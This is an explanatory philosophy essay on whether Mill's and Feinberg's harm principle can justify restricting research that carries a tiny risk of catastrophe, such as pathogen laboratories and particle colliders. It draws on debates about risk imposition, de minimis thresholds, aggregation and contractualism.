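# The Liberal Harm Principle and Research That Carries a Small Risk of Catastrophe

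## What does the harm principle say, and why is risky research hard for it?

The harm principle in liberal political philosophy holds that society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to other people. The British philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the principle its best-known form in *On Liberty* (1859). Much of the later debate about the limits of criminal law starts from either Mill's version or the one that the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed in the 1980s.

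Both men wrote mostly about familiar conduct such as drinking, gambling, trade and pornography. Some scientific research is different, because an experiment can be almost certain to hurt no one and still carry a small chance of killing a great many people who had no say in it. The harm principle may not justify limits on such an experiment, and if it does, it may also justify limits on nearly everything else people do.

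### Mill's principle

Mill wrote that preventing harm to others is "the only purpose for which power can be rightfully exercised" over members of a civilised community against their will. This power includes both legal penalties and "the moral coercion of public opinion", so a campaign of public shaming needs the same justification as a prison sentence. A person's own good is not enough to justify coercing them. If a chemist is ruining her health by working long hours and breathing fumes, her friends may argue and plead with her, but they may not force her to stop as long as the fumes reach nobody else. Mill did not apply the principle to children or, notoriously, to whole societies that he considered backward.

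Harm to others is necessary but not sufficient to justify interference. Someone who wins a post in an overcrowded profession causes a loss to the other candidates, but Mill thought society should leave the winner alone, because mankind does better when people pursue their aims undeterred by such losses. He held that society has jurisdiction over conduct only when it "affects prejudicially the interests of others", and must then consider whether interfering would promote the general welfare. It may well not, because people sometimes act better when left to their own discretion, and trying to control them can do more damage than it prevents. The legal philosopher James Edwards argues in *Harm Principles* that no plausible version of the principle could make harm prevention sufficient, since coercive law must also meet other demands, such as clarity and respect for basic rights.

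Under the harm principle, costs and benefits count only after someone has shown that the conduct threatens other people. Readers sometimes mistake the principle for a kind of cost-benefit analysis, which has no such condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian whose ideas shaped Mill's upbringing, would have people add up the pleasures and pains each option brings to everyone, by their intensity and duration, and choose the option with the greatest total. That sum would include the chemist's own health, so the state could stop her for her own sake if doing so gave the greatest total. It could also close a laboratory merely because the staff would do more good in hospitals. The harm principle excludes both grounds. Mill was still a utilitarian. He called utility "the ultimate appeal on all ethical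 questions" and thought that liberty served people's lasting interests.

The principle also differs from a libertarian theory of rights. Libertarians start from each person's rights over body and property and allow force only against those who violate them. On their view, a walker who crosses a stranger's field and leaves no trace has violated a property right, even though the owner is no worse off. Mill declined to base his argument on "abstract right", and he was willing to compel people to give evidence in court, to share in the common defence and to save a life when they plainly ought to. A strict libertarian would not compel people to do any of these things. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* reviews the long dispute these examples have prompted over whether society may restrict only conduct that causes harm or any conduct whose restriction would prevent harm.

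### Risk in Mill's text

Mill's opening statement of the harm principle mentions harm but not the risk of harm, which he adds in later chapters. In chapter IV, he writes that a case leaves "the province of liberty" and enters that of morality or law whenever there is "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage", to an individual or to the public. A little earlier, he says that a policeman who is drunk on duty deserves punishment, without requiring that any harm resulted. In chapter V, he writes that only "damage, or probability of damage" to the interests of others can justify interference, and that it does not always do so. He also counts guarding against accidents as a proper task of public authority.

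Recent writers include risk in the principle itself. Tahzib, in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, applies it to choices that "harm or risk harming others", and McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi (2025), in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, count reducing a significant risk of harm as a reason for coercion. Nothing in Mill supports the claim that research must stay free until it has hurt someone.

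How much risk justifies interference depends largely on the word "definite", which Mill never defines. He contrasts a definite risk with "merely contingent" injury, which breaches no specific duty to the public and causes no perceptible hurt to "any assignable individual" except the agent. He thinks society can bear that inconvenience for the sake of freedom. A defender of risky research might argue that the harm from a possible accident is contingent in this sense, because the accident may never happen and nobody can name its victims.

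The context counts against this reading. Mill is discussing drinkers and spendthrifts, who mainly harm themselves and so deprive society of what they might have contributed. A leak of a dangerous virus would harm other people directly, and a pandemic would be much more than an inconvenience that society can bear. Mill also allows that a definite risk can be a risk to "the public", so the lack of a named victim does not settle the question. He does not say in this passage how probable or how well established a danger must be to count as definite.

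A more helpful example from Mill is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If officials know that the bridge is unsafe and have no time to warn him, they may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If there is only some danger of a fall, they may warn him but must then let him cross, since only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. This argument for deference works because the man who has the reason also bears the danger. In a hazardous experiment, the researcher has the reason but strangers bear most of the danger, so the researcher's judgement that the risk is worth taking has no special authority over them.

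### Feinberg on harm and consent

Mill never said exactly what harm is. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg says that a person has an interest in something when he stands to gain or lose by how it turns out, and that he suffers harm when someone "invades" that interest by thwarting it. Health and a sufficient income are "welfare interests", which people need whatever else they want from life. An earthquake or a plague can defeat such interests, but only human beings, alone or in organisations, can invade them. On this account, a natural epidemic harms its victims only in the everyday sense of the word, but one that people started by letting a virus out of a laboratory could harm them in the sense that concerns the law.

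Feinberg (1986) states a further condition in *Harm to Self*, where he summarises his earlier volumes on the criminal law. For the purposes of the principle, a harm must both set back someone's interests and wrong that person by violating his or her rights. A trespasser who leaves no trace wrongs the owner without setting back the owner's interests. A boxer whose nose is broken in a fair match suffers a setback but is not wronged, because he agreed to fight. Feinberg relies on an old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, which he renders as "one cannot be wronged by that to which one consents". Valid consent therefore removes the wrong, and with it the state's reason to interfere.

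Mill included in the sphere of liberty any conduct that affects others "only with their free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". Saunders, in *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle*, thinks Mill should have given this clause more weight. Critics have long complained that almost everything a person does affects somebody else, which would leave almost no conduct purely private. Saunders proposes that society may interfere only to prevent harm to which the sufferer has not consented. Under that rule, people keep a large area of freedom even if no act is purely private.

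A virologist who takes a job knowing its hazards has accepted them, but the passengers beside her on the bus home, who are also at risk, have not. When an experiment could endanger whole populations, almost none of the people at risk have consented.

Feinberg gives the harm principle a less strict role than Mill does. He holds that there is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition if it would effectively prevent or reduce harm to others and no equally effective means would do less damage to other values. The only other good reason he accepts is preventing serious offence. He concedes that the bare principle is too vague to apply to merely probable harms, so he adds maxims, including one for weighing a harm's probability against its gravity. With these maxims, he admits, the principle loses "all semblance of factual simplicity and normative neutrality".

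### The hard case

A pathogen laboratory grows dangerous viruses or bacteria, and sometimes alters them, to learn how they spread and how medicine might stop them. A single infected worker or faulty filter could let a transmissible strain escape and start a pandemic.

A particle collider drives protons or atomic nuclei into one another at close to the speed of light so physicists can study what comes out. Critics have alleged that a collision has a very small chance of setting off a process that would destroy the Earth, though most physicists disagree.

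Mill protected scientific opinion without qualification, so society may not interfere with what a physicist or virologist believes. But running a collider or culturing a virus is conduct, and here it creates an externality, the economists' term for a cost or risk that falls on people who take no part in the activity. Factory smoke is the standard example, but the risk from a laboratory or collider differs from it in almost every respect. Smoke is frequent and measurable, it affects identifiable people, and a court can order the factory owner to stop.

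The first difficulty is that the possible loss is vast but unlikely. Suppose an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of killing ten million people. Its expected harm, the loss multiplied by its probability, is ten deaths. By that measure it is as bad as an activity certain to kill ten people. Yet the experiment will probably harm no one, and a researcher could repeat it for a whole career without incident.

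Nobody can identify a pandemic's victims in advance, either, whereas the factory's neighbours can point to the soot they live with and to their own lungs. This is awkward for Feinberg's account, which treats harm as a wrong done to a particular person.

The one-in-a-million figure is also likely to be a guess. Officials can know that a bridge is unsafe, but a collider is dangerous only if some speculative physics is true, and experts may disagree about whether there is any risk, let alone how large it is.

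The damage could also be permanent. Mill is confident in human judgement because people's errors are "corrigible", meaning that people can discover and correct their mistakes through experience and discussion. A society can allow most activities, watch what happens, and tighten the rules later. That would be too late if a disease had become permanently established in the population, and nobody would be left to learn from a catastrophe that killed everyone.

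Finally, the people whom the research endangers may also benefit from it. A polluting factory enriches its owner and harms the neighbours, but a vaccine developed in the pathogen laboratory may save strangers whom the work put at risk. It is then hard to say whether the research as a whole sets back their interests. A ban could also harm the people whom the vaccine would have saved, and nobody can identify them in advance, just as nobody can identify the victims of a leak. Criminal law also does harm of its own. Edwards points out that when a state forbids one activity, people may give up similar lawful activities for fear of prosecution. A virologist might well abandon safe work because it resembles the forbidden kind.

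### Forbidding too much and permitting too much

If every possibility of harm counts, the principle forbids too much. Mill saw this danger in laws meant to prevent crime, because "hardly any part of the legitimate freedom of action" could escape the charge of making some offence easier. The principle would also forbid ordinary activities that risk accidental harm, such as driving to work, which might kill a pedestrian, or opening a school after the holidays, which spreads influenza. In *The harm principle*, Holtug (2002) raises a similar worry about the definition of harm, that the principle no longer protects liberty if any negative effect on a person counts.

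Edwards discusses this objection at length, using the example of a law against picking daisies, which would presumably prevent a few back injuries and allergic reactions. He replies that a complete harm principle would compare prohibition with other means of preventing the harm, and also with doing nothing. This reply works for the daisy law, where little is at stake. It is less reassuring about research, because a critic who is free to imagine any loss can always imagine one large enough to outweigh the drawbacks of a ban. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, describe a similar problem in the control of research that could serve both good and harmful ends. Censorship seems justified in certain cases because the possible misuse is catastrophic, and regulators may then use crude cost-benefit reasoning to excuse far more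 control than the danger warrants.

If officials must instead show a definite harm, the principle permits too much. The version Edwards defends allows a criminal prohibition only if it will probably prevent harm. A ban on the experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster would probably prevent none, because in 999,999 cases out of a million there would be no disaster to prevent. The experiment therefore stays lawful whether the disaster would kill ten people or ten million. A ban on a whole class of experiments might pass the test, but only if the class were large or hazardous enough to make an accident likely. A version that requires the conduct itself to be harmful permits even more, since a laboratory that has run for thirty years without a leak has not caused the harm that a leak would. The experiment would pose the significant risk that McLeod and colleagues write about only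 if significance depends on the size of the possible loss as well as its likelihood.

Edwards mentions another version, on which the conduct must create an unjustified risk of harm. This version suits research better than the others, but applying it requires deciding which risks people may impose on one another without justification, and the meaning of "harm" doesn't settle that. Tahzib makes a general form of this objection. If judgements about harm depend on a prior theory of what people owe each other, that theory decides the hard cases, and the harm principle is little more than shorthand for it. Feinberg came close to agreeing when he wrote that, without supplementary criteria, the principle is "a mere empty receptacle".

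## Is exposing people to a risk already a harm or a wrong?

Mill's principle allows a government to restrict a dangerous experiment even if the danger itself is not a harm, because lowering the chance of a leak helps prevent the deaths a leak would cause. A libertarian who wants to stop the experiment, however, must identify a right that the laboratory has violated before anyone has fallen ill. Negligence law has a similar difficulty with risks that have not yet caused injury. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky argue in *Unrealized Torts* (2002) that it imposes duties to take care not to cause full-blown injuries, not duties to avoid creating risks. Some philosophers also read Mill as allowing restrictions only on conduct that is itself harmful. If risk were already a harm, they could easily explain why the state may stop a dangerous act, as Bowen (2022) points out in *'But You Could Have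 Hurt Me!'*.

Suppose a laboratory spends a year growing a transmissible virus behind an air filter that has a small chance of failing. The filter holds, and the staff destroy the virus when the project ends. If the virus had escaped, a pandemic would have reached a fisherman on another continent within weeks. He never hears about the project, and it causes him no worry or expense. Did the laboratory harm or wrong him by exposing him to that risk?

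Bowen calls such cases pure risk imposition. In his example, a woman plays Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate, the gun does not fire, and she never does it again. If the housemate found out, she might buy a lock or move away, but the discovery would cause those harms, not the risk. Bowen assumes everyone will agree that what the woman did matters morally. Philosophers disagree about why, and not all their explanations apply to laboratory research.

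### Is the risk itself a harm?

The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that being exposed to a risk is itself a harm. She distinguishes the "risk-harm" of being in danger from the "outcome-harm" of actual injury, as Steigleder explains in *Risk and Rights* (2012). Steigleder gives the example of an airline that lets a full plane take off with defects that could make an engine fail. The defects make every passenger more likely to die in a crash, and he agrees with Finkelstein that this added risk alone makes each of them worse off.

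According to Bowen, Finkelstein's view rests on people's desires. Most people want not to be in danger, so if unfulfilled desires make a person's life go worse, endangering them makes their lives go worse. This holds even if the risk doesn't frighten them, because a desire can go unfulfilled without the person knowing. The account can therefore cover the fisherman.

Critics have asked which desires should count. People often want things that are bad for them, so perhaps only informed desires matter. But a fully informed fisherman would know that the filter would hold, so he would have nothing to object to. Bowen replies that someone can know all the relevant facts beforehand, including how often such filters fail, without knowing how things will turn out. A fisherman with that knowledge might still object.

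Bowen's own objection applies however much the fisherman knows. Someone who wants snow only so that he can ski gains nothing from a snowfall if he stays at home. Similarly, the fisherman presumably wants not to be in danger because he wants not to fall ill, and he did not fall ill. Some people may hate being at risk for its own sake, but then the laboratory would have harmed them and not their neighbours who simply want to stay well, which is hard to believe. Zhou's *Undesirably risky affairs* defends the desire-based account but describes it as widely unpopular.

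Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, denies that risks of this kind are harms. Steigleder presents Perry's argument using the example of a workplace toxin that makes a quarter of the men who breathe it seriously ill. If the toxin affects only men with a certain bodily trait, each man who breathes it either has the trait and will fall ill, or lacks it and will not. The 25 per cent figure describes the group, and people rely on it only because they do not know which men have the trait.

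The figure also depends on which group they choose. Placani and Broadhead's *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations* explains this reference class problem with the example of diabetes. If probability means frequency, the probability that a man over 60 is diabetic is the proportion of men over 60 who are. But the same man belongs to many other groups, each with its own proportion of diabetics, and defining probability as frequency doesn't determine which group is the right one. The logician John Venn recognized the problem in the nineteenth century, writing that everything has an indefinite number of properties and so might belong to an indefinite number of classes.

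The laboratory's probability of a leak could likewise differ depending on whether it is classed with all laboratories, with high-security laboratories or with those that have the same make of filter. A new kind of experiment may not belong to any class with a useful record. If the laboratory harmed the fisherman, we should be able to say how badly, but the answer changes with the choice of class even though his life stays the same. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, concludes that imposing a risk in this statistical sense should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if the law requires harm. Treating probability as a degree of belief avoids the choice of class, but Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, objects that a belief in one person's mind cannot by itself damage somebody else's interests.

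Perry later conceded that the toxin example fits only some risks. A different toxin might cause hidden changes in everyone who breathes it, making them more susceptible to illness, and Steigleder counts such changes as harms. The fisherman was not harmed in this way, because nothing from the laboratory ever reached him.

Perry still thinks that imposing a risk can be wrong. In *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003), he starts with the basic interest in not being injured, derives from it an interest in not being at risk, and thinks that rights can protect both. The laboratory could then wrong the fisherman without harming him. That would be enough for a libertarian, who needs only a violated right, but not for Feinberg, whose definition of harm also requires a setback to someone's interests. Critics also doubt that a derived interest is strong enough to impose duties on other people.

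### Lost options and dignity

John Oberdiek, who also writes on the philosophy of tort law, agrees with Perry that risk does no material harm, but he thinks it damages people's autonomy. To lead a life of their own, people need a range of acceptable options, and a risk takes some of those options away. He compares a risk to a trap, which removes the option of stepping where it lies even if nobody steps there. When a bullet flies just past a man's head, he is not free at that moment to step to the left without being killed, whether or not he knows it.

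According to Steigleder, Oberdiek believes that this account escapes the reference class problem. If every red car of a certain model explodes and the blue ones do not, buyers have lost the option of safely driving a red one, no matter how a statistician groups the cars.

It is hard to say which option the fisherman lost. The filter held, so he could go anywhere he could have gone before. The comparison with a trap works best for dangers that people can avoid, and if the virus had escaped and spread around the world, he might have had no safe place to go. Kenneth Simons makes a similar point in his 2018 Jotwell review of Oberdiek's book *Imposing Risk*, using the example of a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could cause fatal bleeding at any time, and nothing the patient does will make this more or less likely. The surgeon has put the patient in grave danger without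 making any particular choice less safe.

Other critics discuss people who have few options to lose. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, imagines someone firing at a person in a coma, and Bowen adds babies and people with advanced Alzheimer's disease. Endangering them is plainly wrong, even though it takes away no option they could have used. Steigleder observes that trenches in a pavement also remove options, but pedestrians have no complaint if the trenches are visible and there is a safe way round. People object to the danger, and the loss of options matters because of it.

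Placani bases her own account on dignity. She describes a daughter who takes aim at her mother from a distance and gives up only because a car blocks her view. The mother is unhurt and suspects nothing, but Placani thinks the mother is already worse off, because her daughter has treated her as a target and so denied her equal moral worth. Placani considers this a harm separate from the death that might have followed. If the daughter had killed her mother, Placani would not count two harms, because the death would include the earlier harm, much as a plant includes the seed it grew from.

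This argument covers only people who create a risk because they want the harm to happen. Placani excludes even the organiser of a drag race who puts obstacles on the course to make it more exciting, since he would be devastated if anyone got hurt. A virologist who makes a virus more transmissible to learn how it spreads does not want anyone to be hurt either. Placani allows that reckless and negligent risks can also offend against dignity, but she does not say which ones do. A laboratory that saved money on filters because only foreigners would suffer might be an example. A careful laboratory also exposes the fisherman to some risk, but not in a way that offends against his dignity.

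Steigleder's explanation fits the laboratory better. Smith and Jones find a pistol on a table, and neither knows whether it is loaded. Smith points it at Jones and pulls the trigger, but the magazine is empty. Jones was never in real danger, but Smith should not have done it, because a reasonable person would have had to assume that the pistol might be loaded. Steigleder concludes that a right not to be harmed implies a right not to be put at risk of harm without sufficient reason, and that the evidence available at the time determines what counts as a risk.

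On this view, the laboratory wronged the fisherman if it had no sufficient reason for endangering him, whether or not the risk itself counts as a harm. His ignorance and good luck make no difference. But whether he was wronged then depends almost entirely on what counts as a sufficient reason.

### The paralysis problem

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of violating someone's rights still violates them. If any probability does, rights forbid too much, and so does the harm principle if every possibility of harm counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) says that a right against every slight increase in danger would make social life impossible. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) calls this the "Paralysis Problem".

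An obvious reply is to set a de minimis threshold, a probability below which a risk is too small to count. Nozick thought that his own tradition could not justify one. It holds that stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. Since it sets no minimum size for a harm that is certain, it is hard to see why it should set a minimum probability. A threshold also suits catastrophic research badly because, like a rule that harm must be probable, it ignores the size of the possible loss. Lowering the threshold as the loss grows would fix this, but then whether the experiment violates anybody's rights would depend partly on the size of the loss. A threshold also leaves open what happens when many people each impose a risk just below it.

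Another reply is that people may sometimes infringe a right as long as they compensate the holder. If they owe compensation only when injury follows, the laboratory owes the fisherman nothing unless he is injured, and his right against the risk itself makes no difference. If they owe compensation for the risk itself, every motorist owes something to every pedestrian she passes, and the laboratory owes a tiny sum to billions of people. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* finds serious practical problems with both thresholds and compensation, and concludes that the objection seems fatal unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold.

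Compensation also has moral limits. Steigleder imagines a woman who drinks coffee while reading a borrowed book. She may risk spilling coffee on it if she can replace it, but not if she couldn't afford a new copy, or if it is a first edition that the author signed for the owner's grandfather. Money can make up for most lost property but not for a death, and a laboratory may be unable to pay for the damage a pandemic causes.

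The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson accepts that other considerations can override a person's right not to be exposed to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the problem of saying when they do the exemption problem. Hansson answers that people may expose each other to risks as part of a fair exchange. One driver may endanger another, for example, because the other may do the same in return and both benefit from being able to drive. People in a complex society exchange different kinds of risks and benefits, so he asks whether exposing a person to a risk is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

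This gives the fisherman a much more definite complaint. He imposes no comparable risk on the virologists, so the exchange is fair only if he gets something else from it, such as access to the vaccines that the research produces. If his country cannot afford them, he carries part of the risk and gets little in return. Steigleder doubts that the test works even for traffic. Pedestrians who never drive do not impose on drivers the risk that drivers impose on them, and if the exchange includes every other kind of risk, it becomes very hard to tell whether it is fair. Judging fairness would be even harder for research, because its benefits may take decades to appear.

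Steigleder tries to avoid the accounting by sorting risks according to how a general rule against them would affect people's rights. A rule that everyone with a bad cold must stay at home would restrict the sick far more than a few days' illness hurts the people they infect. He therefore calls the risk of infecting others an F-risk, or risk to freedom, and holds that people may generally impose such risks. He also counts driving as an F-risk, because a careful driver can control the danger to pedestrians, though he admits that this example is controversial. All other risks are W-risks, or risks to well-being, which people may not impose without special justification. They include risks that seem controllable but would affect a great many people if something went wrong.

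A pathogen laboratory therefore imposes a W-risk, however good its filters are. Steigleder recognises three possible justifications for imposing one. The first is the informed and voluntary consent of the people at risk, which the fisherman has not given. The second is an emergency, in which someone might impose a small risk on some people to save others from a much more certain harm, but this cannot justify a permanent practice. The third is "normative inevitability". A practice meets this condition if it prevents greater risks that nobody can prevent more safely, and if everyone it endangers has better protection for their rights than they would have without it. Society must also help anyone the risk ends up harming.

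Research on a vaccine for a disease that is already spreading could meet these conditions. A collider could not easily meet them, because its purpose is to answer questions in physics, not to protect anyone. Its defenders would have to argue, as most physicists probably would, that it creates no risk in Steigleder's sense, which covers only "real or realistic" possibilities of harm.

Steigleder comes closer than the other respondents to specifying what a regulator should ask. But he concedes that people can disagree about which harms are moderate, and that the inevitability condition can be abused. For example, the director of a virus laboratory can describe almost any experiment as part of the fight against pandemics. Steigleder also suggests that society may have to accept restricting catastrophic risks too much rather than too little, unless the restrictions themselves create catastrophic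 risks. That exception matters for vaccine research, because banning it could leave people defenceless against a natural pandemic.

### The same conduct at two different times

In *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2012), Barbara Fried, a law professor at Stanford, argues that much of this debate is about a problem that does not exist. Nonconsequentialists deny that benefits to some people can simply outweigh serious harm to others, and many of them treat imposing a risk and causing a harm as two kinds of conduct that need separate theories. Fried replies that they are the same conduct judged at different times. Running the laboratory imposes a risk when judged ex ante, by people's prospects before the outcome is known, and either has or has not harmed them when judged ex post, by what actually happens to them.

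The decision to run the laboratory must be made before anyone knows whether there will be a leak, so only the ex ante judgement can guide it. Fried gives the example of a vaccine against AIDS that saves thousands of people and kills one. A court could order the manufacturer to compensate the family without implying that selling the vaccine was wrong. But if the court held that the death made the sale wrong, the company would not know whether to sell the next dose. Likewise, whether the laboratory has a leak does not show whether the experiment was permissible.

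Fried then argues that the idea of harm cannot separate good risks from bad ones. When people have to decide how to act, nearly all conduct is harmful if harm includes risk, and none is if harm includes only completed injuries. Fried accepts that a harm requirement still protects private conduct that does not affect other people's interests, which was Mill's original concern, but a government cannot use it to decide which laboratories to close.

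Rights theorists usually answer that the harm must also be wrongful, or the risk unreasonable. Fried says they either leave it to someone else to define those words or end up weighing expected costs against expected benefits. She cites Feinberg, who weighs a harm's probability and gravity as well as the value of the conduct to the actor and society. Even Nozick admitted that it was difficult to imagine a principled way for the natural-rights tradition to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.

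A rights theorist can accept much of this. The point about timing is an objection to the view that the laboratory can do no wrong until something escapes, but not to Steigleder's view, since he already judges Smith by what Smith should have assumed before pulling the trigger.

The more serious charge is that rights add nothing to cost-benefit analysis. Fried makes this charge against a very broad target. She counts a rule as aggregation, or adding up gains and losses across people, even if it gives extra weight to a fair distribution, unless the weights are so large that they work as absolute limits. Hansson's and Steigleder's conditions are close to such limits. Suppose a laboratory's vaccines will save a thousand lives in the country that funds the laboratory, while the expected harm from a leak is ten deaths, all in a poor country that will never receive the vaccines. Simple addition favours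 the research. Hansson and Steigleder would both object that the people in danger get nothing in return, so they can reach a different conclusion.

How often they do so depends on how broadly they describe the practice. Oberdiek would permit a risk only under a principle that no one could reasonably reject, and he assesses all activities with a similar balance of risks and benefits together. He argues that Amish farmers who refuse to use cars have no good objection to traffic, because they still benefit from a general freedom to take risks of that kind. Simons worries that this again adds up gains and losses across people, which Oberdiek wants to avoid. The laboratory's director could similarly argue that the poor country, though it gains nothing from this vaccine, has gained a great deal from medical research as a whole. If rights theorists accept that argument, they will seldom forbid an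 experiment that a cost-benefit analysis would allow.

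## Can a risk be tiny for each person and still too large?

Feinberg accepts the weighing that rights theorists try to avoid. In *Harm to Others* (1984), he gives legislators a rule for conduct that might hurt someone. The graver the possible harm, the less likely it has to be to justify a ban, and legislators must weigh its gravity and probability against the value of the conduct to the person doing it and to everyone else. A city could therefore forbid a way of storing explosives that will almost certainly never go wrong but would flatten a district if it did. It could also let ambulances drive at speeds it forbids to other cars, because their journeys are more valuable.

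The rule, from the first volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, does not specify how far a harm's improbability offsets its gravity. The simplest answer is to multiply the harm's probability by its gravity. American negligence law has a well-known formula of this kind, named after Judge Learned Hand and discussed by Simons (2007). Under it, a person is careless if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. *Dual-use decision making* quotes a similar proposal by Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid for research that could serve both good and harmful ends. They would multiply the probability of a bad outcome by its disvalue, though they admit that this measures the danger only "crudely". If Feinberg's rule works in the same way, it compares expected harms.

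### Eight hundred expected deaths

An experiment with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive would have an expected harm of 800 deaths. Suppose a factory's fumes were certain to kill 800 people somewhere in the world, with everyone equally likely to be among them. Each person would have the same 1 in 10 million chance of dying from the factory as from the experiment.

| | Experiment | Factory |
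|---|---|---|
| Chance that anyone dies | 1 in 10 million | Certain |
| Deaths if anyone dies | 8 billion | 800 |
| Expected deaths | 800 | 800 |
| Added risk to each person | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |

Regulators who use a de minimis threshold often set it at about 1 in a million. The risk to each person here is ten times smaller, so the threshold would exempt both the experiment and the factory. In a world of 8 billion people, it would exempt any activity expected to kill fewer than 8,000, as long as the risk were spread evenly over everybody. If regulators instead applied the threshold to the chance that anyone will die, they would have to stop the factory, but the experiment would still be exempt.

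The expected harm is an equally strong reason to stop both, and whether that reason prevails depends on the value of the conduct. Suppose the experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a vaccine that would save a million lives. It would then save 1,000 lives in expectation, which exceeds the 800 expected deaths, so the rule favours allowing it. If the experiment would only measure the mass of a particle more precisely, its defenders would have to argue that this knowledge is worth 800 lives.

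### When the experiments add up

If laboratories around the world run 1,000 such experiments a year for a century, and the risks are independent, the probability that all 100,000 go safely is (1 − 1/10,000,000) raised to the power of 100,000, or about 99 per cent. Although each experiment is far below the threshold, there is about a 1 per cent chance that one of them kills everyone, which is an expected loss of about 80 million lives.

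Everyday risks add up in the same way. In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar thinks a person is permitted to run some risk of killing a pedestrian while driving to the shop for popcorn and chocolate. But if enough people make enough such trips, one of them is eventually sure to kill someone.

Regulators could apply the threshold to a whole year's experiments. The annual risk to each person is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the threshold. But the result then depends on how regulators group the experiments. If 200 institutes each run five a year, each institute imposes a risk of only 1 in 2 million, and all of them are exempt again.

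Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, explain how the law can restrict conduct that does little or no harm in each instance. They separate two readings of Mill that other writers often conflate. The harmful conduct principle covers only acts that are themselves harmful or dangerous, while the harm prevention principle covers any type of act whose prohibition would efficiently prevent harm. Only the harm prevention principle can support a legal blood alcohol limit, because the limit applies even to drivers who know that they can drive safely above it. Duff and Marshall make a similar point about throwing garbage into a river, which threatens public health only if many people do it.

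The harm prevention principle could also support a cap on the number of experiments each year, although the comparison with the river is not exact. One household's garbage could never make a town ill, but any one of the experiments could kill everyone on its own. Only the probability of catastrophe accumulates. A thousand factories a year would also kill 80 million people over the century, but people would notice the deaths and could close the factories. The experiments have a 99 per cent chance of harming no one over the century, so people would probably see no sign that they were dangerous.

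Accumulated risk is therefore awkward for any rule that depends on what will probably happen, including the version of the harm principle that Edwards defends. A ban on all 100,000 experiments has a 99 per cent chance of preventing no deaths, so under this version they must all stay lawful. At the same rate of 1,000 a year, a disaster would become more likely than not only after nearly 7,000 years.

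A comparison of expected harms and benefits avoids this difficulty but has the opposite fault. If each experiment is expected to save 1,000 lives and cause 800 deaths, then 100,000 of them are expected to save 100 million lives and cause 80 million deaths. The expected benefits still exceed the expected harms, even though repetition has turned a negligible chance of extinction into one that most people would find alarming. In practice the benefits would probably shrink, since researchers would learn less from the last experiments than from the first, and a regulator who noticed this could stop the programme earlier.

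### Justifying the risk to each person

Contractualists object to adding up deaths in this way. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed a version of contractualism in which conduct is permissible only under principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, and Scanlon compares their objections in pairs, regardless of how many people share each one. One person who would die can therefore reject a principle whose only benefit is to spare a million people a headache.

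The result depends on what people know when they object. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends ex ante contractualism, which judges a risk by the prospects it gives each person. Ex post contractualists let people object as if they already knew what would happen to them. Fried's *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* illustrates the difference with a case in which rescuers can reach either five people on one rock or one person on another. Someone who doesn't yet know where she will be stranded will want them to save the five, because she is five times as likely to be in that group as to be alone. Once she learns that she is the one alone, she will almost certainly want them to save her instead.

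Ex ante, the experiment and the factory are the same. Each person compares a 1 in 10 million chance of dying with whatever the activity offers in return, and people regularly accept larger risks for small conveniences. If the benefits reach everyone, nobody seems to have a strong objection to either. Fried objects that the ex ante view "proves too little". When risks and benefits are spread fairly evenly, the principle that gives each person the best prospects is also roughly the one that produces the greatest total, so contractualists end up aggregating after all. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), by the philosopher Aaron James, raises the same worry that the view may recommend the same things as cost-benefit analysis. The ex ante view still differs from cost-benefit analysis when the benefits are uneven, because the fisherman can object if he bears the risk and will never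 receive the vaccine.

But he can't object that everyone else would die with him, except insofar as this makes his own prospects worse. Suppose inspectors have time either to stop the experiment or to protect 100 laboratory workers, each of whom has a 1 in 100 chance of a fatal infection. Stopping the experiment prevents 800 expected deaths, and protecting the workers prevents one. Ex ante contractualists who ignore numbers must help the workers, because each worker has much more at stake than any member of the public. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John 2014) discusses this conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk, which John takes from the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose. He thinks ex ante contractualism fits most people's intuitions in many such cases but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them.

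The view also depends heavily on whether anyone can name the victims. If the factory's owner obtained a list of the 800 people who would die, each of them would face certain death and could reject the principle that allows the factory to run. Without the list, the same 800 people would die, but nobody would have a serious objection beforehand. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, considers this dependence on irrelevant information about identity one of the ex ante view's main faults. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism also can't explain why the victims of a permitted risk should receive reasonable compensation.

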